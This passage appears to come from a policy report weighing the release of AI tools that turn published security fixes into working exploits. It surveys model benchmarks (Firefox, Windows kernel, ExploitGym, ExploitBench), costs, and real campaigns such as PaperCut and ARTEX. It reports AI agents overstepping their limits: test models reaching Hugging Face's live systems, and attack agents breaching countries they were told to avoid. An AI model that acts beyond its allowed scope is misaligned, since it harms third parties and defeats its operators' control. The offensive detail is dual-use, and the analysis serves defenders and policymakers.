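Confirmation also works better for some flaws than for others. Czarniak explains that a crash is easy to recognise, whereas judging whether someone has bypassed a business rule requires knowing what the rule was meant to do. Even a working PoC may not matter much, for example if the attacker needs administrator access and gains nothing beyond it.

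### Deciding what to patch first

Many organizations treat the existence of a PoC as a reason to patch sooner. Czarniak gives a sample formula that scores each flaw from 0 to 100, with 40% of the score depending on the threat. A flaw gets 25 for threat if its exploit is theoretical and very complex, 75 if a PoC exists, and 100 if relevant attackers already use it. A new PoC can therefore add 20 points to the total. Official data can also record that a PoC exists. In one record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, CISA lists the state of exploitation as "poc".

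A published proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) makes a flaw more urgent to patch largely because it helps attackers, so the added urgency is not a gain from publishing it. Defenders do gain when they run a PoC against their own systems to find out which are exposed. They need access to the PoC to do this, but it does not have to be public.

### Building test sets

Few collections of runnable vulnerabilities exist. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs in isolated environments to add to them. Wang and colleagues used TxRay to build a collection of 196 blockchain incidents.

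Such collections vary in quality. The 71 successes that Lotfi and colleagues list include three of the OpenSSL and Rust flaws whose PoCs failed the audit in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, so the audit probably covered some of their work. A scanner tuned to PoCs that fail this way could detect the wrong thing.

Old vulnerabilities that few systems still have are good enough for most test sets. Tests of AI tools are an exception, because the model's training data may include those vulnerabilities.

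### The Balancer attack and the value of speed

The case for fast reproduction is strongest when an attack is under way and other systems share the flaw. Wang and colleagues cite the theft from Balancer on 3 November 2025 as an example. Balancer pools users' deposits and lets traders exchange one asset for another. In some trades, its code rounded an amount down when it should have rounded up, so the trader paid slightly too little. The error was normally negligible, but the thieves found a way to make it large. They took more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

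Certora, the security firm that found the cause, gives its own timeline in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack*. The pause times below are less certain. They come from Crypto Radar News' *Balancer Identifies Root Cause of $116 Million Exploit* (2025), a blog post relaying Balancer's preliminary report. The information on StakeWise's recovery comes from AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*.

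| Time on 3 November 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:46 | Malicious transactions begin, and monitors raise alerts within minutes |
| 08:06 to 08:07 | An automatic system pauses the newer pools |
| About 09:16 | StakeWise, the issuer of some of the stolen tokens, recovers about $21 million |
| 10:30 | Certora identifies the rounding error, 2 hours and 44 minutes after the start |
| 12:15 | Balancer contacts Certora, which tells it the cause |
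| 16:00 | Certora shares its initial analysis with Balancer |

Meanwhile, the mistaken theory about access controls was spreading. The Record's *More than $100 million stolen in exploit of Balancer DeFi protocol* attributed it to security experts, and an explainer from the security firm Halborn repeats it. Other projects had copied Balancer's code. If their staff had checked only the access controls, they would have missed the rounding error. According to Bankless, thieves took $3.4 million from one of these projects, Beets. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports that copycats repeated the attack on other networks within minutes.

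Trying to reproduce the theft might have exposed the mistake, since a PoC built on the wrong cause should fail. But TxRay would not have helped much, because this was one of the attacks it failed to explain.

A faster explanation might also not have saved much money. AMBCrypto, reporting Balancer's full postmortem, says that defenders protected or recovered $45.7 million. The pause protected $19.3 million of this, and StakeWise recovered about $21 million. Defenders used alerts and controls they had set up beforehand to secure this roughly $40 million before Certora identified the cause. Certora then took another hour and 45 minutes to tell Balancer, a delay that no reproduction tool would have shortened.

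The correct explanation did prove useful later. Certora checked that Balancer's newest version was safe and then looked for the flaw in other types of pool. Balancer and Certora moved $4.1 million out of pools that were at risk but that nobody had yet attacked, according to a proposal to Balancer's members (Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*). The block numbers listed in the proposal suggest that they did so about nine days after the theft.

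That rescue is a measured case of analysis changing what defenders did, but it does not clearly show the value of a runnable PoC. The rescuers presumably needed working code to get the money out, but the proposal does not describe their method. Outside rescuers, who returned another $3.9 million, provide more direct evidence. One of them, BitFinding, saved about $964,000 by getting its own transactions in ahead of the thieves'. Working attack code was clearly valuable there, though TxRay would have been far too slow to supply it.

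### Who can act on the output

Before a fix exists, a maintainer can use a PoC to help write one, but administrators who depend on that maintainer can only watch for attacks, filter traffic or disconnect the system. Czarniak cites Mandiant's finding that the mean time to exploit has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that exploitation comes, on average, a week before the patch. A few very early attacks can lower a mean, so this does not show that most flaws are attacked before a patch exists.

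Some systems stay vulnerable even after everyone understands the flaw. Balancer could no longer pause many of its older pools, which it described as "outside the pause window" in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *DeFi Protocol Balancer Loses Over $120m in Cyber Heist*. Even an immediate, correct explanation of the attack would not have restored that ability. Depositors could still withdraw, and Bankless reports that one took out $6.5 million within 30 minutes. Berachain's operators took the more drastic step of halting their whole network to protect an exchange that used Balancer's code.

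A detection rule is often more useful than an exploit for a device that its owner cannot patch, provided the device or the network around it keeps suitable logs. A rule does not remove the flaw, and many rules flag failed attempts, so someone still has to investigate the alerts. The hospital in the Lanternbox example could have used a detection rule from April until its maintenance window in September. A working exploit would mostly have confirmed what the hospital already knew from the advisory, that version 4.1 was unsafe.

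## Estimating what attackers gain

A reproduction tool's marginal uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with it and what they could do without it. A thief who already has a working Lanternbox exploit gains nothing from a tool that would build another, but one who has no exploit and cannot write one might gain a lot, unless a general AI model would do the same job for a similar price.

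There are four questions to ask about uplift. Does the tool save skill, time or money, or does it widen the set of targets?

| Does the tool... | Large gain | Small gain |
|---|---|---|
| save skill? | Someone who cannot read Lanternbox's code gets a working exploit | A specialist gets an exploit they could have written |
| save time? | The exploit is ready on 31 March, when every user is exposed | The exploit is ready on 10 September, after the hospital has updated |
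| save money? | Exploits for minor flaws become cheap enough to be worth building | The attacker expects to steal millions and would have paid an expert anyway |
| widen the set of targets? | The tool works on programs that attackers used to ignore | The tool works only on flaws that already have public exploits |

The answers depend on the attacker as well as the tool. A well-funded spy agency might save only a few days, while a petty criminal might gain an ability they never had. The questions also overlap, because an exploit that can be built for $2,000, rather than by an expert working for a month, may be worth building for a much less valuable target.

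### Replaying an attack and reusing its lesson

Repeating a past attack on the same victim often gains an attacker nothing, because the first attack has already emptied the pool of money on the blockchain. TxRay's replays work because they run on a private copy of the blockchain that still contains the money.

The danger is that someone uses what an attack revealed against other systems that still have the flaw. The thieves who robbed Beets did this with Balancer's rounding error. They needed a second project that had the same flaw and still held money, and an attack that suited it. Many of TxRay's PoCs avoid the original thief's addresses and values, so they need less adapting for a new target.

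With ordinary software, replay and reuse differ less, because thousands of organizations run identical copies of a program. An exploit that worked on one hospital's Lanternbox 4.1 may work on another hospital's with little or no change. According to Xiao and colleagues, N-days have done most of their harm on systems that are slow or hard to patch, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which may have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the manufacturer for updates. They expect these systems to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper, though their experiments covered only Firefox and Windows.

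A developer can estimate the harm from one exploit by asking how many installations still lack the fix, or how many similar blockchain projects still hold money. That number falls over time. A tool that reproduces exploits does not lose its value in the same way, because each month's fixes reveal new flaws for it to work on. The number of disclosed flaws is also growing. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organizations in June 2026. That was more than three times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

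### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Deriving an exploit from a fix used to take specialists weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. They also mention the WannaCry attack, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. But WannaCry's makers used a leaked exploit, so that interval is weak evidence of how long it takes to work backwards from a patch.

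To measure how much AI shortens this work, the researchers gave six of Anthropic's models the public code changes for 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. They also provided the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and did not see the advisory or the original bug report. The researchers also removed the developers' test for each fix, which might have shown how to trigger the flaw.

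Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 of its 14 crashes within 40 minutes. The researchers then gave the models a working PoC for each flaw and asked for an exploit. An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file the engine should not have been able to reach, and did so on the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours.

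For the first exploit, the fixed version of Firefox came out 18 days after the fix became public. An attacker with the same model could in principle have had a working exploit for almost all of that time. This is a projection, because the experiment took place later, on fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, and the models were told that each change was a security fix. Mozilla describes such changes as ordinary improvements when it publishes them, according to the German AI site KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), so a real attacker would first have had to identify the security fix.

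The times are also the best of three attempts. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of the 18 flaws, it produced a crash every time for seven of them. For the others, an attacker might need several tries, and each try costs money.

The Windows experiment was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026. The models got what an attacker could have on the day of the patch, mainly the old and new program files, an automatic reconstruction of the old code and Microsoft's short advisory. Each model started as a user with few privileges on a live Windows machine and had to gain full control of it.

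Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 flaws, for about $2,200 in total. It turned eight of them into full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. On the usual Windows Autopatch schedule, it would have finished all eight before any device received the patch.

Microsoft had rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Defenders who postpone patches for flaws with low ratings are relying on estimates of which flaws human experts find worth exploiting, and a tool that costs $2,000 to run may change those estimates.

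These results overstate what an ordinary Anthropic customer could have done, because the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards. The Firefox exploits also ran against the JavaScript engine alone, whereas in the full browser the engine runs inside a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a compromised part of the program can reach. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a full compromise requires one exploit for the process that displays the page and another to escape from the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that Firefox's layers of defence would have been effective against some earlier exploits that Claude had built. All 21 Windows flaws let a user who is already on the machine gain more control over it, so an attacker would first need some other way in.

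Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise". Their figures support a weaker claim. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and the eight Windows exploits cost almost $16,000. The experimenters were also security and AI researchers who had built the test setup. The study shows that the model needs little help once it is running, but nobody tested whether a novice could get it running.

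Even so, the time saving is large. If the real figures were ten times higher, the first Firefox exploit would have taken ten hours and a Windows exploit would have cost $20,000, both still well within reach of an organized criminal group.

### Epoch AI's test with an open-weight model

Epoch AI ran a more realistic test on the complete Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The test used GLM 5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026 and anyone can download.

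For each attack, GLM 5.3 received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the public information available on that version's release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes that were in Mozilla's public code but not yet in the released browser, then gave it no further help. According to KIberblick, the model identified which changes concerned security and chose which flaws to use and how to combine them. This covers the step that Anthropic's Firefox experiment left out.

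The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A page like this could steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep a person logged in to other sites. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

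In one attempt that Ament and colleagues describe, the model found a fix for a memory error and used the error to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections still kept it from reaching the file. The model then added further stages to the attack, working out why attempts had crashed and dropping approaches that failed, until a visit to the page was enough to reach the file.

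Every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw from a published fix with a second flaw that nobody had published, so the result partly reflects discovery rather than reproduction. A tool that only reproduces known flaws would not have found the second one. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Attacks of this kind should now be harder until someone finds a replacement, so the $1,000 is not a permanent price for turning a Firefox fix into an attack.

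The price also leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would not need all of this, since part of it served to keep the experiment safe and limited to information from the right dates. But a first-time attacker would probably pay more than $1,000, and would need some knowledge to notice when the setup was wrong. Ament and colleagues designed the test to resemble an attack by an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but neither their study nor Anthropic's had an actual beginner do the work.

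Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around another $100,000 on them. They do not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks using better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the failure shows that success against one well-defended browser does not automatically carry over to another.

GLM 5.3 also matters because the public can download it. When Anthropic ran its study, Mythos Preview was available only to selected organizations, so the public could not have repeated the work with the same model. By October, GLM 5.3 was attacking the complete browser. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading closed ones by only a few months, and on one set of cyber tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it.

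### From a crash to an exploit

Many reproduction tools stop at a crash, so what attackers gain from them depends partly on how hard it is to turn a crash into a working exploit. ExploitGym measures this difficulty directly. It gives an AI agent an input that triggers a known flaw, a description of the flaw, and the source code. The agent must then run code with privileges it should not have. A second AI agent reviews each success to confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

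The 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences and gave the models two hours per task. Mythos Preview built 157 exploits (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built 120 (13%), and the other five models each built between 4 and 54. Turning the defences on substantially reduced success rates, but the models still built some exploits.

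For most of these flaws, then, even the best model of the time failed to produce an exploit from the crash. Failed attempts also raise the cost per exploit. GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost an average of $23, but the total cost of all its attempts works out to about $259 for each of its 120 exploits. An attacker who could tell in advance which flaws the model could exploit would pay closer to $23.

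Newer models do better. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, with six hours per ExploitGym task, Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed 130. The longer time limit accounts for some of the improvement over the spring results, but probably not all of it for Z.ai's models, since GLM-5.1 produced only four exploits with a two-hour limit.

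The same article shows that a crash count is a weak measure of a model's capability. GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same on CyberGym (84.5% and 83.8%), but Mythos 5 completed almost twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym. Anthropic's n-day study found a similar pattern between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model.

| Test | Model | Flaws triggered | Flaws exploited |
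|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, 18 fixes | Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Firefox engine, 18 fixes | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| Windows kernel, 21 fixes | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Windows kernel, 21 fixes | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

On both targets, Mythos Preview triggered only three more flaws than Opus 4.8. Almost all of its advantage was in what it could do after triggering a crash.

*ExploitBench* shows where the weaker models get stuck. It gives agents the fix for one of 41 flaws in V8 but no PoC, and they attack the normal release version with all its defences on. In the first published results, from May 2026, the eight public models routinely reached the faulty code and often crashed the engine. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the engine's internal sandbox, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview took full control with 18 of the 41 flaws.

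How far the public models got depended heavily on the type of flaw. They got furthest with errors in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in a browser, and almost nowhere with flaws in the part of the engine that speeds up JavaScript while it runs. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds. A developer who argues that a tool is safe because it covers only flaws that are hard for models to exploit should therefore expect that argument to weaken with the next model.

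ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps, so a model can score points without fully exploiting a flaw. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government AI testing bodies, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% without fully exploiting any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable models exploited 20 on average. In August, Z.ai reported scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Those scores place GLM-5.3 well above Kimi K3, but they are not the share of flaws that each model exploited.

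Other evidence shows that GLM-5.3 can build exploits from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so with sophisticated exploits. They point out that defenders can use the same ability.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that give a user more privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is about 55 exploits for every 100 flaws reproduced. GPT-5.5 had earlier exploited 22 of 193 kernel flaws, or 11%, in ExploitGym's two-hour test. The two sets of flaws are different, and the time limits and defences may be too, so the fivefold difference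 doesn't measure the rate of progress. But it is large enough that the spring results are a poor guide to what the best models can now do with a crash.

How much a crash-only PoC helps an attacker depends on the attacker's model. Someone with a weak model may be unable to use the PoC, while someone with a strong one may be able to finish the exploit but could probably have produced the crash as well. The PoC may most help attackers in between, whose model is good at building exploits but missed this particular flaw.

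### The other steps of an attack

An attacker has to deliver the exploit undetected and may then have to move through the victim's network to reach anything valuable. If these steps are what hold attackers back, a tool that only builds exploits helps them little.

Experts disagree about how much exploit building matters. Xiao and colleagues describe it as the step that scarce expertise has historically limited most. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal ecosystem. Criminals can buy ready-made attack tools and access to victims' networks from each other. Saxe thinks a private AI agent that helps with many tasks at once could change their work.

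Both views can be correct for different attackers. A group that wants to exploit a vulnerability before its victims install the patch needs a new exploit quickly and may lack the people to write one. A group that buys stolen passwords may not need an exploit. Saxe's argument is a reason to expect less uplift from a narrow reproduction tool than from a general agent, and it applies most strongly to tools that leave the user to carry out the rest of the attack after the PoC.

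General agents are getting better at the later steps. UK AISI / CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and the models started with access to the network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network was weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the intruder.

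In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the strongest result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. GLM-5.3 could attack six versions of Firefox, but it was still unreliable at carrying an attack through to the end.

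The leading closed models were more reliable on the simulated company network. According to UK AISI / CAISI, four that the public can use had completed the 32-step attack in earlier tests, and the most capable did so in six and seven of ten attempts. That assessment dates from the summer of 2026, and models such as GPT-6 Cyber have appeared since.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards and the network's builders had deliberately included a route for the attack. Even so, the fact that an exploit is only one step of an attack is less reassuring than it used to be, because the strongest models can now attempt many of the later steps.

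### What a specialised tool still adds

If a general model can already turn a fix into an exploit, an attacker does not need a special reproduction tool. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much the tool adds to the best model an attacker could use anyway. A high success rate is not enough to show that the tool adds much, since the model might have achieved almost the same rate alone.

The two patch studies used simple setups. Anthropic's models had little more than a command line and a text editor, plus a few scripts for the Windows tests, and Epoch AI also used only a few basic tools. Neither study used a large system of cooperating agents like those in TxRay or CVE-GENIE. Neither proponents of specialised tools nor critics of their release can therefore assume that attackers need such a system for every kind of flaw.

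Studies that keep the model the same and change the tool provide better evidence. TxRay explained more than three times as many new blockchain attacks as a simple agent, and Cve2PoC more than doubled the success rate of the general agent OpenHands on one collection of flaws. However, the models in these comparisons are now old, and a newer model may be able to do much of the tools' work on its own.

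ExploitBench tested this possibility directly by running the models in a plain setup, with coaching during the task, and with the model makers' own command-line agents. The extra support sometimes saved time and money, but it rarely changed which flaws a model could exploit. The exception was GPT-5.5, which gained full control through one V8 flaw only when it ran in OpenAI's own agent, though it had come close without support. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws with no special support, so the choice of model mattered far more than the support it received.

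The result may not hold for other kinds of work. ExploitBench provides the installed vulnerable program, the fix, and a reliable checker. CVE-GENIE has to assemble all of these, and TxRay has to find the relevant transactions on the blockchain. A tool can save an attacker a lot of effort on these steps even if the model writes the exploit equally well without it. Epoch AI's preparation costs suggest that this effort can be expensive, but they don't show how much of it a published tool would remove.

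A useful measurement before release would compare three setups on the same recent flaws:

- a general agent running the strongest model that the public can download
- the new tool running that same model
- the new tool running the strongest model that the public can rent, with its normal safeguards on

The difference between the first two shows how much the tool helps an attacker who wants to avoid a provider's controls. The third shows whether those controls still work when the tool breaks the job into smaller tasks. Each setup should have the same budget, and the developers should count both exploits and crashes and record the time to the first success and the total cost, including failures. To learn how much skill an attacker needs, they would also need people with little security experience to try the setups, because an expert may fix a small problem without noticing that it would have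 stopped a beginner.

Suppose someone repeated TxRay's comparison today and the simple agent explained 16 of the 20 attacks instead of five. TxRay's 17 would then be an uplift of one attack in 20, and its effect on time and cost would matter more than its success rate. If the simple agent still explained only five, TxRay would be giving attackers something that the general model did not.

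## Checking the record of misuse and accidents

Attackers already use AI agents to turn published fixes into working exploits. Investigators documented two such operations in the second half of 2026, and in both the attacker seems to have developed their own method of writing exploits. In other cases, attackers used exploit code or general hacking tools published by others. No case below is known to involve a reproduction tool from academic researchers, such as CVE-GENIE or TxRay. This is only weak evidence that nobody has misused one, because such misuse would be hard to detect.

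### Exploits that attackers built from fixes

The closest match to a reproduction tool in criminal hands is exploit_agent, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant described on 16 November 2026. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they found it on a server an attacker had left exposed. The tool monitored popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, wrote an exploit for the flaw and launched it, all without human help. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that the targets were French websites and that Russian-language clues suggest a Russian-speaking operator.

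The framework appears to be the attacker's own. It does the same main job as CVE-GENIE, but it also spots the fix beforehand and carries out the attack afterward. The discovery shows that somebody has automated the whole chain and aimed it at real sites. The discovery is much weaker evidence of harm, because an attack on a website may fail.

An attack campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing, left a fuller record. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attacks with a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

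| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the versions from before and after the fix, and searches for public exploits |
| 31 August, 15:54 | The attacker's agents compare the versions and develop exploits |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organization, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker confirms full control of that organization's network |
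| 1 September, 08:30 | Hundreds of agents begin the main campaign and break into 11 organizations in 26 seconds |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in of the campaign |

The attacker started with an empty folder and reached a real victim in just under four hours. A customer who took five days to install the fix was too late. Other attackers had been faster, since SC Media describes the flaws as "actively exploited" when PaperCut issued its emergency patches.

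The agents broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries, and GreyNoise identified 395 of the organizations that ran them. Of these systems, 204 were in education, probably because PaperCut has many customers in that sector. The attacker harvested login credentials from 280 systems but gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations. That number might have grown, because the attacker had not followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or pass the access to someone else.

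GreyNoise concludes that the attacker developed the exploits with AI. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool, which the attacker had connected to a DeepSeek model instead of an OpenAI one. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reaches a similar conclusion from files that the attacker had left in an exposed directory. The files include comparisons of patched and unpatched versions and work on a proof of concept.

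The notes to *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026), the SANS Internet Storm Center's daily security podcast, list a public PaperCut exploit that appeared at about the same time. The attacker had searched for public exploits the day before, and so may have borrowed from somebody else's code. But someone who had downloaded a working exploit would have had little reason to compare the two versions of the program, so GreyNoise's explanation remains more likely.

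For the rest of the attack, the attacker relied heavily on other people's work. GreyNoise found a library of about two dozen publicly available tools, most of them for use after a break-in. It included two published PoCs for a 2023 flaw in a different product, although GreyNoise did not see the attacker use everything in the library. A reproduction tool would have supplied the exploit for the freshly patched flaw, which this attacker could make without one.

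### Exploits and tools that attackers took from others

An attacker who cannot build an exploit may be able to download one. On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, published its analysis of an actor who used DeepSeek and existing exploit tools. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a summary from a security center at the University of Texas, describes how the AI agent chose its target. The operator had sent one instruction through the messaging app Telegram. When the first target proved unpromising, the agent compared how widely ten product families were installed and searched GitHub for popular exploit code from 2026. It chose a flaw with the highest possible severity score and an already published exploit that had 258 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

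This case is better evidence of where the agent got its exploit than of the damage it did, because choosing a target does not mean breaking into it. The case matters to anyone who plans to release a collection of PoCs along with a tool, because an agent that picks exploits by popularity and severity has no use for a framework that takes hours to set up but could use the finished PoCs immediately.

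ARTEX is the best-documented case of attackers using a published tool. It is an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins authorized by a system's owner. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agents do most of the rest, from finding weak systems to copying data. Attackers began using it within weeks of its release, though sources differ on the release date. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its release on GitHub to July 2026 and its first known misuse to August, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August.

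According to the FBI, attackers using ARTEX stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another group used it against a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for IT departments, and gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. Such a group could probably have done much of this without ARTEX, so the tool probably added less harm than attackers did with it.

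ARTEX's developer had said that it was for authorized testing. On 8 October the developer posted a statement that malicious actors had abused it, denied responsibility for their crimes, and withdrew ARTEX from GitHub. By then, other people had made copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition also existed.

The withdrawal does not seem to have reduced the number of users. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary, repeats a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels that were reachable from the internet at some point between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer had removed the original tool. Some panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, and those counting may have become better at recognising the tool. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* gives a lower figure of about 4,100 internet addresses that might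 host ARTEX. Even so, if nine in ten of the known panels appeared after the withdrawal, the developer removed the tool far too late to contain it.

ARTEX is a poor guide to what would happen if a reproduction tool were released, because it does a different job. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), such attacks generally combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrator control. They do not depend mainly on exploits for known flaws. ARTEX also handles the rest of the attack, which a tool like CVE-GENIE leaves to the user, so a reproduction tool would probably attract fewer criminals. But ARTEX does show how quickly attackers can adopt a published security tool, and that its author cannot withdraw it.

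CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as other frameworks of the same type that the agency has seen attackers use. CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It does not give a number or link any incident to a particular tool, so HexStrike AI, which dates from 2025, counts as a misused tool with no known victim.

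At least some of the others started as openly published projects. OODA Loop's *PentAGI* describes PentAGI as an open-source system that automates an entire penetration test. The code for CyberStrikeAI has been on GitHub since November 2025, and researchers at the security firm Team Cymru saw 21 internet addresses running it in one week of January 2026, according to an article reposted on longform.social, though running such a tool is not itself an attack.

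In CISA's experience, these frameworks let attackers move faster and target more organizations, but the attackers exploit the same vulnerabilities with the same techniques as before. This agrees with the PaperCut case, where the attackers used familiar techniques after the break-in and only the speed was unusual.

### Two cases that have little to do with reproduction

Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoy systems that record attacks. On 17 October 2026, one of them recorded an attempt to exploit two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Moses, Amazon's head of security, points out that this was four days before the public learned of the flaws. Emergency patches came out on 21 October, and attackers compromised real systems, according to the vulnerability-tracking site OffSeq.

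The flaws were still under embargo on 17 October, meaning the maintainers knew about them but had not yet published anything. A tool that starts from a public fix or a catalogue entry would have had nothing to work from. The attacker may have found the flaws independently or learned about them through a leak. A single attempt from an anonymous address is not enough evidence to tell which, or whether AI was involved. The case is part of the history of coordinated disclosure and should not be counted as misuse of exploit reproduction.

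In the second case, the attacker hardly used exploits. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Arete, drawing on Amazon's investigation, reports that the attacker got in through weak or reused passwords on management pages open to the internet. They were good at automation but had little skill in exploit development, and struggled in networks whose owners had applied patches and enforced access controls.

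This campaign shows that an attacker can do a lot of damage without a reproduction tool. It also suggests that such a tool might help someone who can automate attacks on hundreds of organizations but can't write an exploit, because it would provide the exploit, at least for systems that still have the flaw.

### When a test reaches outsiders

Harm can occur without an attacker or a release. In 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. ExploitGym's targets do not include Hugging Face's live systems.

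The incident is evidence that measuring a model's ability to build exploits can itself put third parties at risk. A research team that keeps its tool private has still run it many times, often with a model whose safeguards are switched off. If the test environment is not fully isolated, keeping the tool private does not protect people outside that environment.

The PaperCut campaign is a second example of agents crossing a limit. The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. According to GreyNoise's country figures, they still broke into 20 systems in eight of those countries. GreyNoise does not know why. Agents may also fail to follow a researcher's instruction to stay inside a test.

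### Whether researchers' tools were the source

The answer depends on whom one counts as a researcher and on what they released.

| Case | Where the attack tool or exploit came from | What the attacker exploited |
|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Apparently the attacker's own | Flaws with a published fix |
| PaperCut | Exploits the attacker made with a general coding agent, plus public hacking tools | Flaws with a four-day-old fix |
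| Unit 42's case | Published exploit code that an AI agent chose | A known flaw |
| ARTEX | A published framework, later withdrawn | Mainly configuration mistakes |
| HexStrike AI and others on CISA's list | Mostly published frameworks | The same flaws as before |
| PHP | Unknown | Flaws under embargo |
| FortiGate | Commercial AI services and the attacker's own scripts | Weak passwords |

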